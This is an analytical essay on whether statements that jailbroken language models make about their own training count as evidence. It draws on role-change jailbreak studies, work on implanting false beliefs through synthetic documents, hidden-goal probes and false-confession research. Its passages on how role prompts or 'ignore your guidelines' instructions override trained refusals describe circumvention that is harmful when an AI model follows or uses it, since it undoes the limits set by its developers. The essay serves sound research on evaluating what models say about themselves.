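# Can Statements Extracted from Jailbroken Language Models Count as Evidence about Their Own Training?

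## Where a model's statements about its training come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, readily answer questions about who built them, what text they learned from and which rules they follow. Developers train models to decline some of these questions, but some users get past the refusals and publish the answers. An extracted statement is one that a model makes about itself only after a user has got past a refusal. A log or screenshot is usually enough to show that the model produced the statement, but it is much harder to tell whether the statement is evidence for what it claims about the model's training.

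Several groups may be tempted to ask a model about its training. Authors who sue AI companies want to show that their books were in the training data, companies suspect competitors of copying their models, and safety auditors look for aims that a model might conceal. Journalists also ask models about themselves. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, once gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci an account of a change to its instructions, including the alleged text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeated the account but warned that chatbots in general, and Grok in particular, are not to be trusted on such a point. Other outlets have been less careful, and *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* criticizes headlines that reported an apology from Grok. Developers collect such statements too. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that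 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has committed to interviewing each model it retires about that model's development and deployment.

### How developers build an assistant

A language model is a network whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. The resulting model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well add another, because questions often come in lists. But it can continue text in almost any voice, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character in the story.

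Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set character and rules. Typically the developer first fine-tunes the model, training it further on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and then adjusts it toward answers that human raters or an automated judge prefer. Post-training text is a small share of the total. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains about 4.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.6 billion, or roughly one in 2,900, are from post-training.

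Yet much of what a model says about itself comes from that small share of its training data. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections of training text. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older pretraining corpus, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In the dialogues that taught OLMo 2 to act as an assistant, the rate is about 2,664 per billion. Someone chose those dialogues deliberately, whereas web text ends up in a corpus more or less by accident.

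According to Marks and colleagues, the "I" in a chatbot's answer refers to the assistant character, which post-training selects and refines from the many characters that pretraining made available. They say it is an open question how far this account explains a model's behavior. It fits a result that Šekrst found in a small version of OLMo 2. With the usual formatting, which marks where the assistant's turn begins, 33.8 percent of the model's continuations were written in the first person as an AI. The figure fell to 5.2 percent when the same weights were used without those markers.

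Operators also shape the assistant through the system prompt, which is text they place before the conversation. The model receives this text each time, but the user normally does not see it. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, without any training or change to the model's weights.

### What a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak is input designed to make a model say what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on persistence and others disguise the request, but a common type gives the model a different role in which refusal would be out of place. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested role-changing jailbreaks on three open models. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when asked the same questions without the role.

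The same researchers also recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text, while the models answered as themselves and while they played some 275 other roles. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and the researchers could push a model along it by adding to its activations. When they told Qwen 3 32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer still named Alibaba. When they pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

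The Qwen answer is evidence against the idea that a jailbreak simply lets a model speak freely. The model identified its maker correctly as the trained assistant, but answered as a fictional Brazilian when pushed out of that role. Pushing on activations is a cruder method than a jailbreak, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Milder pressure can also move models away from the assistant role. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that coding questions kept the models in character, while messages pressing them to reflect on their own processes made them drift. An interrogation about training consists largely of such messages.

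A plain instruction can be enough to change a model's statements about itself. Šekrst asked the small OLMo 2 model 25 times whether it was conscious, and 23 of its answers were no. When it was told to set its guidelines aside and answer plainly, 19 of 25 answers were yes, even though the instruction gave it no new information about itself.

### Training leaves no diary

During training, the model predicts some text, and the software calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly before moving to the next batch. This procedure does not record that the step took place, who chose the text or why. Someone who learned French at school usually remembers the classroom too, but a model learns the language without forming a memory of being taught.

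However, a model can retain some trace of the order in which it learned facts. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model on six sets of facts about people under invented names, one set after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more rounds of training the model on all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model could also state the training stage in words with about 80 percent accuracy, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned it to answer that question. Distinguishing newer facts from older ones is also very different from remembering being trained.

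Tracing an output to its source requires tools outside the model. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, searches an index of all 3.2 billion training documents for passages that match an answer word for word. It needs the complete training data, which most companies do not release. Liu and colleagues warn that even a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

### Five sources for a statement about training

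If a model has no access to a record of its training, its statements about that training must come from somewhere else, and there are five possible sources.

The simplest source is the current context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers: the system prompt, any documents or search results, and the conversation so far. A model can copy from this text very accurately. The context includes the questioner's own words, along with any theory about the model that the questions reveal.

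Another source is memorized text, meaning training text stored in the weights closely enough that the model can reproduce it. A model can reproduce a passage without having any information about where it came from or what it was for.

A model can also learn facts about itself from documents, the same way it learns other facts. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Developers can use this effect deliberately. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a training pipeline that begins by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents about the rules it is meant to follow. The method also works for falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false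 facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted. The resulting beliefs stood up to argument better than beliefs instilled by a statement in the prompt. A model can therefore firmly hold a false belief about its own origins.

A model can also describe some regularities in its own behavior without having read about them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code, without training either to describe itself. When asked about their tendencies, the gambling model gave answers that matched its training every time, and the coding model did so in 82 to 85 percent of cases. Of the sources on this list, this comes closest to knowledge of one's own training,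 but it is knowledge of the result. One test question told the gambling model that it had been fine-tuned and asked only in which direction, so the model only had to identify its tendency.

Such self-description also varies in accuracy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about their habits with human ratings of what they did. The average correlation was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Models were better at reporting how wordy they are (0.40).

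The remaining source is a guess based on what AI systems are generally like. Pretraining corpora contain a great deal about chatbots, real and fictional, and a model can build a plausible answer from it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of a model's self-description comes from this kind of guessing. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like give up a correct answer under pushback, and compared the predictions with the measured rates. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it better, at 0.35. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was that models reported less harmful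 behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The wording of an answer doesn't show which of the five sources produced it, and one answer can draw on several. For example, an answer may combine a rule copied from the system prompt with a guess about why the operator wrote it, both in the same tone.

### The kinds of claim people extract

The claims that people extract fall into six kinds, and the sources serve some of them far better than others.

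A model's claims about its current instructions have the best basis, because the instructions are in its context. In February 2025, users of the social network X pointed to a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder confirmed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without asking. The line was easy to check because xAI leaves Grok's prompts open to inspection. But the context usually holds only the current version of the prompt, and a model that describes how the prompt changed, or who changed it, is drawing on something else.

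A model cannot see its training documents when it answers, so only memorization can support a claim that it is quoting one exactly. An example is the account of Claude's values that a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the system prompt, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Learning from documents about the rules can support a paraphrase. A model may also follow a rule it cannot recite. In a later step of the pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a model is given the rules and writes answers, and the developers then train on those answers without including the rules.

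The most common statement models make about their own training is the date at which their knowledge stops, which is a claim about the contents of the training data. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes how Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues checked such dates by feeding models successive versions of the same documents and measuring how well the models predicted each one. In many cases the model's information on a topic ended well before the date it claimed. Models typically learn the date itself from documents, and sometimes from the wrong ones. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* mentions a false cutoff that OLMoTrace traced to examples in the fine-tuning data. If a model recites a long passage from a book, that is far better evidence that the book was in the corpus than the model's statement that it was, because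 a model has no list of its training documents unless some document contained one.

A model can correctly state its name and maker if the system prompt includes them or post-training taught them. Otherwise, its answer is a guess, which tends to be the assistant its training text mentions most. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) records a model called Spark that introduced itself as ChatGPT.

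Claims about training methods and events are the least reliable. Suppose a model outputs the claim that its developer penalized it for criticizing the company. The claim may come from text that described developers in general, or this one, doing so. The model may be able to report correctly that it avoids such criticism, but the avoidance could equally come from curated dialogues or the tone of the pretraining text. The model has no access to the training run, which would show the cause.

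Finally, safety auditors most want to hear about hidden goals. If training has given a model an unusual goal, the model might be able to describe it, either because it recognizes a pattern in its own behavior or because its training included documents about the goal. It can also make one up. Marks and colleagues report a test in which Claude Opus 4's reasoning opened with prewritten text that assumed it had a secret goal. The model then said the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. It took the idea that it had a secret goal from the prewritten text and the goal itself from decades of stories about machines. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training would have encouraged that goal.

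## When a statement counts as evidence

The paperclip answer is fairly good evidence that Claude Opus 4's training text included stories about machines that make paperclips, but poor evidence about the model's goals. If we treat the answer as testimony, meaning a statement offered as true, its value depends on whether the speaker knows the facts and is honest about them. We can also treat it as a trace and ask what caused it, which doesn't require trusting the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it.

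The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, similarly distinguished what an utterance means from what it carries information about. If Herman says he won't come to a party, his words mean only that. They may also carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he speaks English. For Dretske, a signal carries information about a condition only if it depends lawfully on that condition. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a room across town, even if both are at 72 degrees, because its reading would have been the same had the other room been colder. Likewise, if a model would have named a certain newspaper as a source whether or not it had learned from that newspaper, its statement carries no information about whether it did, even if the statement is correct.

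Knowledge cutoffs, which outsiders can measure, show how much a model's testimony about its training can differ from the traces training left in its answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which accuracy dropped. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its answers stayed accurate for events until late 2024, and xAI gives the cutoff as November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its accuracy held up until September 2023, and OpenAI gives July 2024. The measured dates are estimates, partly because some models refuse questions about events after the cutoff they claim. But Grok-4's correct answers about events in 2024 show that the cutoff it gave was wrong.

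Sometimes a single detail is enough to make a statement count as evidence, even if we don't trust the model's word. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model whose system prompt gave November 2023 as its cutoff. The model produced information about Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 15 meeting that had become public only on November 8. The prompt didn't mention the meeting, so the detail most likely came from training text written after the announcement.

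Even a false statement can help identify what a model was trained on. OLMoTrace traced the wrong cutoff date to the fine-tuning examples that the model had learned it from.

### Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's output can be testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) quotes Jennifer Lackey's definition, under which someone testifies by an act of communication if they reasonably intend it to convey some information, or if others reasonably take it to convey that information. A chatbot's answer seems to meet the second condition, but Lackey reserves testimony for persons because only they have intentions, desires and motives.

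Elizabeth Fricker reaches a similar verdict, starting from recorded train announcements. She calls them fake testimony because they sound like a person telling someone something, when no person is. In *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), she extends the label to ChatGPT. But she accepts that people learn from such voices. A traveler who discovers that an announcement is automated still has good reason to believe it.

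Freiman traces the exclusion of machines from testimony to three assumptions: a testifier must have intentions, be open to blame as a rational agent, and be open to trust in the full sense, which includes the possibility of betrayal. Freiman agrees that machines fail on all three and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". To qualify, an output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate it with no other human directly involved, and the hearer must experience it much as they would a person's statement. The people and institutions behind the system remain responsible for its truth.

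These conditions describe how an output is produced and how it strikes the hearer. An invented story about a training run can meet them as easily as an accurate one. Freiman's definition of knowledge gained this way excludes the invented story only by adding a requirement that the proposition be true. Deciding whether the label applies therefore doesn't tell an investigator whether to believe the statement. The test in *AI assertion* bears more directly on jailbreaks. It requires that a system's outputs have the function of describing things and that others be able to sanction the system for them. Models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. A jailbreak that puts an assistant into a fictional role arguably makes it fail too, because a character's lines don't have the function of describing the system that writes them.

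An older dispute is more useful in practice. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Many reductionists add that reliability has to be judged subject by subject, because a friend who is always right about her own taste in music may be unreliable about politics. When models talk about their training, the two views lead to much the same conclusion. The wrong cutoff dates and the weak self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar measured are reasons for doubt, so even a non-reductionist now needs more than the statement itself to believe it.

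Petruzella (2026) objects that people apply such doubts selectively. They treat AI answers as testimony when they check them for truth, correct them and cite them as sources, but dismiss anything an AI system says about its inner states. Petruzella finds no principled ground for this exception. One possible ground is that anyone can compile a track record for a model's answers about chemistry, but not yet for its statements about inner states. Statements about training fall somewhere in between, because the developer can check most of them and outsiders can check a few.

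### The likelihood ratio

Dretske set a very high bar for information: given the signal, the probability of the condition has to be 1. One of his reasons was that anything less gets lost along a chain. If each of two links holds with probability 0.91, the chain as a whole may hold with a probability of only 0.83. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, and an investigator who adopted it would have to throw out nearly all evidence. Bayes' rule handles evidence that falls short of certainty. In its odds form, it reads:

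odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the model would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however confident the statement sounds.

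Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a model asked whether its training data included a certain private archive says yes 30 percent of the time if the archive was included and 5 percent of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio of one yes is 30 divided by 5, or 6. An investigator who had put the chance of inclusion at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should now put the odds at 6 to 9, a 40 percent chance.

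If pressure adds 40 percentage points to both figures, the model answers yes 70 percent of the time when the claim is true and 45 percent when it is false, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. The same investigator's confidence in the claim would rise from 10 percent to only about 15. Although the model now answers yes to true claims more than twice as often, each yes is much weaker evidence. A no is slightly stronger evidence than before, because the model gave it despite the pressure. A confession is likewise weak evidence if the same interrogation would have made an innocent suspect confess.

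Pressure doesn't always have this effect. If it merely doubled both rates, to 60 and 10 percent, the ratio would still be 6. Pressure could even make answers more informative. A developer might have trained the model so thoroughly to avoid the subject that it says yes 1 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false. A yes would then be worthless as evidence, but it would become informative if a jailbreak moved the rates to 30 and 5 percent. This is the best case for extracted statements, and it depends on the jailbreak increasing the rate of yes answers by a larger factor for true claims than for false ones. A transcript in which the model finally says yes can't show that, because it doesn't include the model's response to a false claim under the same pressure.

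### Asking twenty times

People who publish extracted statements have often tried more than once. Suppose a user asks the invented model the question 20 times, without added pressure, and reports that it said yes. The relevant probability is then the chance of at least one yes in 20 attempts. This is 1 minus 0.7 to the 20th power, or 99.9 percent, if the claim is true, and 1 minus 0.95 to the 20th power, or 64 percent, if it is false. The ratio is about 1.6, compared with 6 when the question is asked once. A screenshot of the yes looks identical in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell how strong the evidence is.

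Reporting every answer appears to solve the problem. Suppose 6 of the 20 answers were yes. Each yes multiplies the odds by 6, and each of the 14 other answers multiplies them by 0.70 divided by 0.95, or about 0.74. The product is about 650, which raises the investigator's probability from 10 percent to nearly 99 percent.

That calculation holds only if the answers are independent given the truth, meaning that once one knows whether the claim is true, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Samples from a single model don't meet this condition. The model computes probabilities for each next token, and the software draws from them at random. Twenty answers to one question are therefore 20 draws from the same probabilities, set by the same weights. If those weights make yes more likely for a bad reason, such as a false rumor in the training text, that reason affects all 20 answers.

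Suppose, as before, that any model says yes 30 percent of the time if the claim is true. If the claim is false, suppose now that five models in six never say yes, while the sixth has read a rumor and says yes 30 percent of the time. The average for false claims is still 5 percent, so a single yes still has a ratio of 6. But 6 yeses in 20 answers now also have a ratio of 6, because a model that has read the rumor is exactly as likely to give them as one that learned from the archive. The additional answers help us estimate how often this model says yes, but not why.

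When several users get the same statement from one model, their reports don't corroborate each other. Agreement between different models may not add much evidence either, since they are trained on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Dretske's "xerox principle" holds that a perfect copy preserves the information in the original. But the copy adds none, so repeating a claim from one source doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

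Repeated sampling is the right method for questions about a model's behavior. In Šekrst's experiment on OLMo 2, 25 answers to one question might not be independent, and so might amount to little more than one observation. She therefore checked her main comparison separately on ten propositions about inner life, and the difference went in the same direction for all ten. That supports a conclusion about how OLMo 2 talks, but it doesn't show whether its statements are true. Her argument about their truth begins with two conditions.

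### Šekrst's two conditions

The reference condition is that a first-person report is about a system only if the word "I" in it refers to that system. An actor who says "I am Danish" during *Hamlet* has not reported her nationality. The causation condition is that a report is testimony about a state only if that state helped to produce the report. If someone says it is raining, the rain is normally part of the reason they said so. An old recording of the same sentence gives a listener no information about today's weather, even if the speaker was honest and correct when recording it. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the question the same.

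Šekrst then looked for when in training models start making statements about consciousness. She used Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining text predates most chatbot transcripts, and OLMo 2, whose developer has released intermediate versions from every stage of training. Before post-training, the models hardly ever spoke as machines. Of 42,500 continuations from a small Pythia model, 62 contained a first-person statement as an AI, and she read all 62 and found them accidental. The OLMo 2 base model produced 765 such statements, but 74 percent came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot, where the model could write a machine's lines without speaking as a machine itself. Šekrst concludes that reports from base models fail the reference condition.

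Post-training changed this. She had expected OLMo 2 to learn to deny feelings from its pretraining text, which contains some chatbot transcripts. Instead, the probability of completing "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining. It then rose from 0.0013 to 0.25 in the first stage of post-training, on about 0.65 billion tokens of curated dialogue. After the next stage, which trained the model toward the preferred one of two answers, it answered yes to 12.4 percent of plain questions about inner life, down from 25.2 percent.

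The causation condition bears on this second stage. Whoever or whatever chose the preferred answers could see only text, so nothing in the procedure would have detected an inner life if the model had one. The model would deny having one just as often either way, so as far as this training goes, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The finished assistant's answers also depend on how a question is worded. It gave 23 denials in 25 answers, but 19 assertions when told to ignore its guidelines, and 15 denials and 9 assertions when told to answer in one word without hedging. In a larger set of questions about inner life, the model answered no 58.8 percent of the time, and 92 percent when the prompt began by stating that it had no inner life. Someone in pain would be unlikely to deny it merely because the questioner had just said they weren't. Šekrst leaves open whether "I" refers to the assistant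 in these answers, but argues that no single fact about the model could make them all true.

Šekrst told two versions of OLMo 2 to ignore their guidelines and asked whether they were conscious. The version from the first stage of post-training asserted consciousness in only 3 of 25 answers, against 19 of 25 for the released model. When the model was asked plainly, without that instruction, the later stages had made it less likely to claim consciousness. In this case, then, the instruction brought out a response that later training had created or strengthened. People who use jailbreaks often assume that they reveal an earlier, more honest layer that later training has covered over. If that were so here, the earlier version should have claimed consciousness at least as often as the released model.

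The trained denials are therefore no better as evidence than the extracted affirmations. "Yes, I am conscious" is not a discovery, since the answer depends on the prompt, and a company that offers "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness" as reassurance is only quoting dialogues it curated itself.

Other researchers read affirmations more generously. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that prompts directing a model's attention to its own processing reliably produce reports of experience in GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and that the descriptions are closely similar across the three. According to Šekrst, they also found that suppressing internal features linked to deception made such reports more common, which would fit the idea that models are performing when they deny having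 experiences. She replies that a model can draw on human descriptions of experience without representing this as pretense, in which case the deception features wouldn't be involved. The similarity between the models' descriptions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since all of them learned from a great deal of human writing about consciousness. David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), pointed out that a system's talk of consciousness is much weaker evidence if its training included such writing. The training makes the talk likely even if the system isn't conscious, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

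Šekrst's experiment has clear limits. Her models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than commercial chatbots, which also go through much more post-training. A program sorted the answers by matching phrases in the first 300 characters, so it missed doubts that a model expressed later. Tracing a statement's wording to its source also doesn't prove that nothing else contributed to the statement. People learn how to talk about pain from other people, too, but independent evidence shows that their reports vary with the injury. Šekrst therefore concludes that the causation condition has not been met, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot be met.

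### From consciousness to training

Claims about consciousness are unusually hard to assess because nobody can look up the right answer, whereas training left records, at least with the developer. The two conditions still apply to claims about training, but they serve a different purpose than they do for claims about consciousness.

The reference condition applies to models almost unchanged, and violations are easy to recognize. When Spark introduced itself as ChatGPT, any details about "my" training might have been accurate for ChatGPT. A model can also repeat a fact about an earlier version of itself. When Qwen answered as an economist from São Paulo, "I" referred to a fictional person who had never undergone model training.

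The causation condition should require that the particular fact made a difference to the statement. Requiring only that the statement depend on training would let every statement pass, since all of a model's outputs do. A recital of three pages from a novel meets the stricter condition, because the model could hardly have produced them without that text. A bare statement that the novel was in the corpus fails if the model is drawing on news reports that AI companies use such novels, because it would have produced the same statement had the developer left this one out.

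The gambling model's description of its own preference for risk passes the same test, but any explanation it gave of why its developers wanted it to gamble would fail.

Šekrst combines her conditions into a standard for admitting self-reports as evidence, but one part of it gives the wrong result for statements about training. Under that part, it counts against a report if someone selected training text to install it, unless the report can be shown to depend on an independently identified internal state. This makes sense for reports of consciousness, because the people who selected the text didn't know whether the model was conscious. But a developer does know which company made a model and roughly when its data ends. If the developer trains the model to state these facts, the statements are as reliable as the developer.

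Extracted statements usually lack this backing, because the developer rarely chose to have the model produce them. A jailbroken model might still output something accurate that it learned from a document about its own training. But the user can't assume the developer checked it, and needs another reason to believe it.

The standard also requires that an answer stay the same however the question is framed. This is a sensible but low minimum for testimony about training, since a model can repeat a false belief learned from documents just as consistently. Stability matters much less for a trace, such as a recited passage, because one recitation can still be evidence even if the model refused nine earlier requests to continue the passage.

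The likelihood ratio explains why one success can be enough. In the invented example, the model said yes to a false claim 5 percent of the time, so 20 attempts were likely to produce at least one yes. Suppose instead that a model that had never encountered a passage had a one in a billion chance of producing it word for word. A thousand attempts would raise that chance to about one in a million, so a user who reported only the success would still have strong evidence. Luck would then be a less serious concern than the possibility that the user pasted part of the passage into the conversation, or that the model learned it from a review that quoted it.

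## What research on false confessions shows about pressure

Psychologists who study police interrogation have measured how often guilty and innocent people confess under the same pressure, a comparison that a jailbreak transcript doesn't provide. The comparison matters to courts because innocent people sometimes confess. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that false confessions played a part in nearly 30 percent of the US cases in which DNA testing exonerated someone. In a larger registry of more than 3,600 exonerations of every kind, 13 percent of the people wrongly convicted had confessed. Nobody knows the overall rate of false confessions, because the registries leave out suspects whom police released before trial and innocent people who are still in prison.

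In some of these cases the truth came out independently of anything the suspect said. In Vermont in 1819, Stephen Boorn was about to hang for a murder he had confessed to when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. In more recent cases, records have placed the confessor somewhere else at the time of the crime, or DNA has pointed to a different attacker.

### Three kinds of false confession

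In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three types, and researchers still use the division. The first type, the voluntary false confession, is made without any pressure from police. For example, about 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son. Some people who confess voluntarily want notoriety and some can't tell fact from fantasy, but the most common motive may be to protect the real offender.

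In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows they are innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or to get something in return, such as sleep or a phone call. Five teenagers confessed to the 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park, each expecting the police to let him go afterward. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and they were not exonerated for 13 years.

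In an internalized false confession, the suspect comes to believe the accusation. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten and bloodied in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test could not be wrong. He said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and then he described slashing her throat. Such beliefs often fade, but some last. In Nebraska, DNA evidence cleared six people of a murder 20 years after the confessions, and two of them still had vivid memories of committing it.

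Someone who makes an internalized false confession believes it, so a sincere confession can still be false. Listeners also aren't good at telling true confessions from false ones. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) had students and police investigators judge ten confessions by prison inmates, half of them true and half invented for the study. Neither group did well, though the students were generally more accurate than the investigators, who were more confident.

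### The computer crash

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, produced false confessions in a lab. They gave students a typing task and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The researchers had set the computer to crash anyway, and the experimenter then accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first. A second student, secretly working for the researchers, then said either that she had seen them hit the key or that she hadn't seen what happened. In the first case, 94 percent signed a confession, compared with 48 percent in the second.

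Typing speed mattered too, presumably because people who type fast are less sure what they pressed. The share who signed rose from 35 percent with a slow pace and no false witness to 100 percent with a fast pace and a false witness. Nash and Wade (2009) note in *Innocent but Proven Guilty* that 65 percent of that last group later told another of the researchers' helpers that they had hit the key. Kassin and Kiechel took this as a sign that these participants now believed it, though some may have been sticking to what they had signed.

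Nash and Wade used doctored video instead of a witness. The video seemed to show participants stealing from the bank in a computerized gambling game. According to Kassin and colleagues, all of the participants confessed and most came to believe they had done it.

### More confessions, each worth less

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) pointed out two limitations of the computer-crash design in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*. All the participants are innocent, so the experiment can't show how pressure affects true confessions. They also may not know whether they brushed a key, whereas most real suspects know whether they committed the crime.

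Russano and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which some participants were guilty and all of them knew whether they were. They recruited 330 undergraduates, supposedly for a study of decision making. Each student was told to solve some logic problems alone and others with a partner, who was secretly part of the research team. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help with a problem she was supposed to solve alone, and most students gave her an answer. In the innocent condition, she didn't ask.

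An experimenter who didn't know which students were guilty then accused each one of sharing an answer. He said the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and he asked the student to sign a confession. Students who refused heard the same script up to three more times.

The researchers varied two tactics. The first was minimization, or playing down the offense. The experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. The other was a deal. Students who signed would have to come back for another session without credit, while those who refused would have to face the professor, with the implication that this would be worse. The researchers excluded 34 students, mostly because they had declined to help the partner or had seen through the study. The results for the remaining 296 were:

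| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Together, the tactics nearly doubled the rate of true confessions, but they also made false confessions about seven times as common. As a result, the likelihood ratio of a confession, shown in the last column, fell by almost three-quarters. An interrogator who looked only at the guilty students would call the tactics a success.

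About half the students in the experiment were guilty. In such a group, about 88 percent of confessions would be true if the interrogator used neither tactic, and about 67 percent if the interrogator used both. If only one suspect in ten were guilty, about 46 percent of confessions would be true with neither tactic and about 18 percent with both.

The statistical tests found no sign that the tactics affected guilty and innocent students differently. The ratio fell largely because nearly half of the guilty students confessed without any tactic, so their rate could only slightly more than double, while the innocent students' rate could grow far more. If hardly any guilty students had confessed without pressure, as with a model trained to avoid a subject, the rate of true confessions could have grown more too.

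Pressure also made denials more informative. With neither tactic, 94 percent of innocent students and 54 percent of guilty ones refused to sign, so innocent students were about 1.7 times as likely to refuse. With both tactics, they were about 4.4 times as likely to refuse.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each percentage is based on about 37 students. The 6 percent is about two people, and one more false confession would have lowered the first ratio below 6. The low ratio for the combined tactics is more reliable, since about 16 innocent students signed.

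The pressure students reported feeling was a poor guide to its effect on them. Minimization made guilty students much more likely to sign, but they didn't report feeling more pressure than guilty students who hadn't experienced it. Innocent students who experienced minimization did report feeling more pressure than those who hadn't.

### Yielding and shifting

Some people give in to pressure more easily than others. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, who co-wrote the 2025 review, developed a scale in the 1980s to measure this suggestibility. The examiner reads a short story aloud, asks the person to recall it, and asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. For example, if the story mentions a stolen bag without giving its color, a question might ask whether the bag was black or brown. The number of misleading suggestions the person accepts is their yield score. The examiner then tells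 them firmly that they have made mistakes, however well they did, and asks all the questions again. The number of answers that change is their shift score.

The two scores appear to have different causes. According to Kassin and colleagues, yield depends mostly on cognitive factors, while shift is related to anxiety and self-esteem. Someone who remembers little of the story may go along with a leading question because they have nothing to check it against, while someone who remembers it well may still change a correct answer because the examiner seems displeased.

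Otgaar and colleagues (2021) combined the available studies and found that suggestible people are more likely to confess falsely. The difference in suggestibility was large in studies of real cases, at 1.09 standard deviations, but only 0.33 in experiments. Real cases involve far more pressure than researchers can ethically apply, but it is often hard to establish whether the confessions were false.

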